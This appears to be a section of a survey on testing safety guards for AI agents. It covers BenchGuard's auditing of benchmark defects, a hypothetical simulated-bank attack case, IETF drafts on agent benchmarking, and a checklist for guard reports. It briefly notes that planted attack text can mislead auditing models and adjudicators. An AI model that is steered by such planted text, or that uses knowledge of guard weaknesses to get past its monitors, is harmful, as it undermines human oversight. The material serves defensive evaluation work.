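A run can finish normally and still give a wrong result because the task is faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to look for such faults. For each task, a model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring program and the environment settings together, and searches for contradictions between them.

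The tool found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that had already gone through several rounds of human review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another required a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scoring program checked for the drugs' names, so it would have rejected a correct answer.

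Tu and colleagues also ran five models on 50 biology tasks that experts had reviewed separately. Together the models identified 20 of the experts' 24 issues (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13. The audit cost $14.38 and produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so people still have to check which are real.

BenchGuard's stated scope excludes agents whose actions have irreversible effects in the real world, such as buying things or sending email. Its approach might still work for a test with a simulated bank, where the auditor would compare the written policy, the attacker's goal, the starting records and the state check. Suppose an attack is meant to break the €500 cap with a €100 transfer, but the ledger starts with no transfers recorded that day. The policy would permit the transfer, so a guard would be right to allow it. However, the auditing model would have to read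 the planted attack text, which could mislead it as it can mislead an adjudicator.

### What a report should state

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for guards. Two July 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, add requirements for testing agents in general. Han and colleagues' draft covers security, and Contreras's *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations* (2026) covers agents that manage computer networks.

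Neither draft is an IETF standard. The IETF's website lists Contreras's as an individual draft. Han and colleagues' draft names an IETF working group in its heading, but its file name begins with "draft-han", the form for an individual submission, rather than "draft-ietf", the form for a draft adopted by a working group. Both drafts are marked as work in progress and expire in January 2027.

Han and colleagues combine 55 measures into a score out of 100, with weights that the evaluator can adjust, so two evaluators could give the same results different scores. Their advice on disclosure is more useful for testing guards. They warn that if evaluators don't disclose what they tested and under what conditions, readers may assume that one version's score applies to the whole product line.

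Together with the controls above, these proposals suggest that a report on a guard should state:

- The exact policy, which of its rules a program can check, and which facts the guard takes on trust, such as the time or the list of approved recipients.
- The agent's model and version, settings, instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and anything it retains between runs. Contreras asks for all of these.
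- Where the guard sits, what the harness does if the guard fails to answer, and whether the agent can see that a block has occurred.
- What counts as a successful attack, how many attempts each case allows, and whether one success is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the meaning of "attack success rate" differs between studies and even within them.
- The number of harms in each arm, with detection and enforcement reported separately.
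- The miss rate and false-block rate at the setting in use, as Ray asks, and the number of benign tasks completed with and without the guard.
- The number of tasks whose outcome changed in each direction, the same numbers for two unguarded runs, and an upper limit for any result of zero.
- The share of inconclusive runs and the share in which the agent called at least one tool.
- The seeds, tool order and evidence order, and how many verdicts changed when the tester varied them.
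- Which results came from a state check and which from an adjudicator, how each scorer performed on cases with known outcomes, and whether the agent, guard and adjudicator use related models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmarks record how independent a defence is.
- What the attacker knew about the guard, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could see the results.
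- For any statistical guarantee, which examples the tester used for calibration, why real violations should resemble them, and how much manipulation the guarantee allows for.
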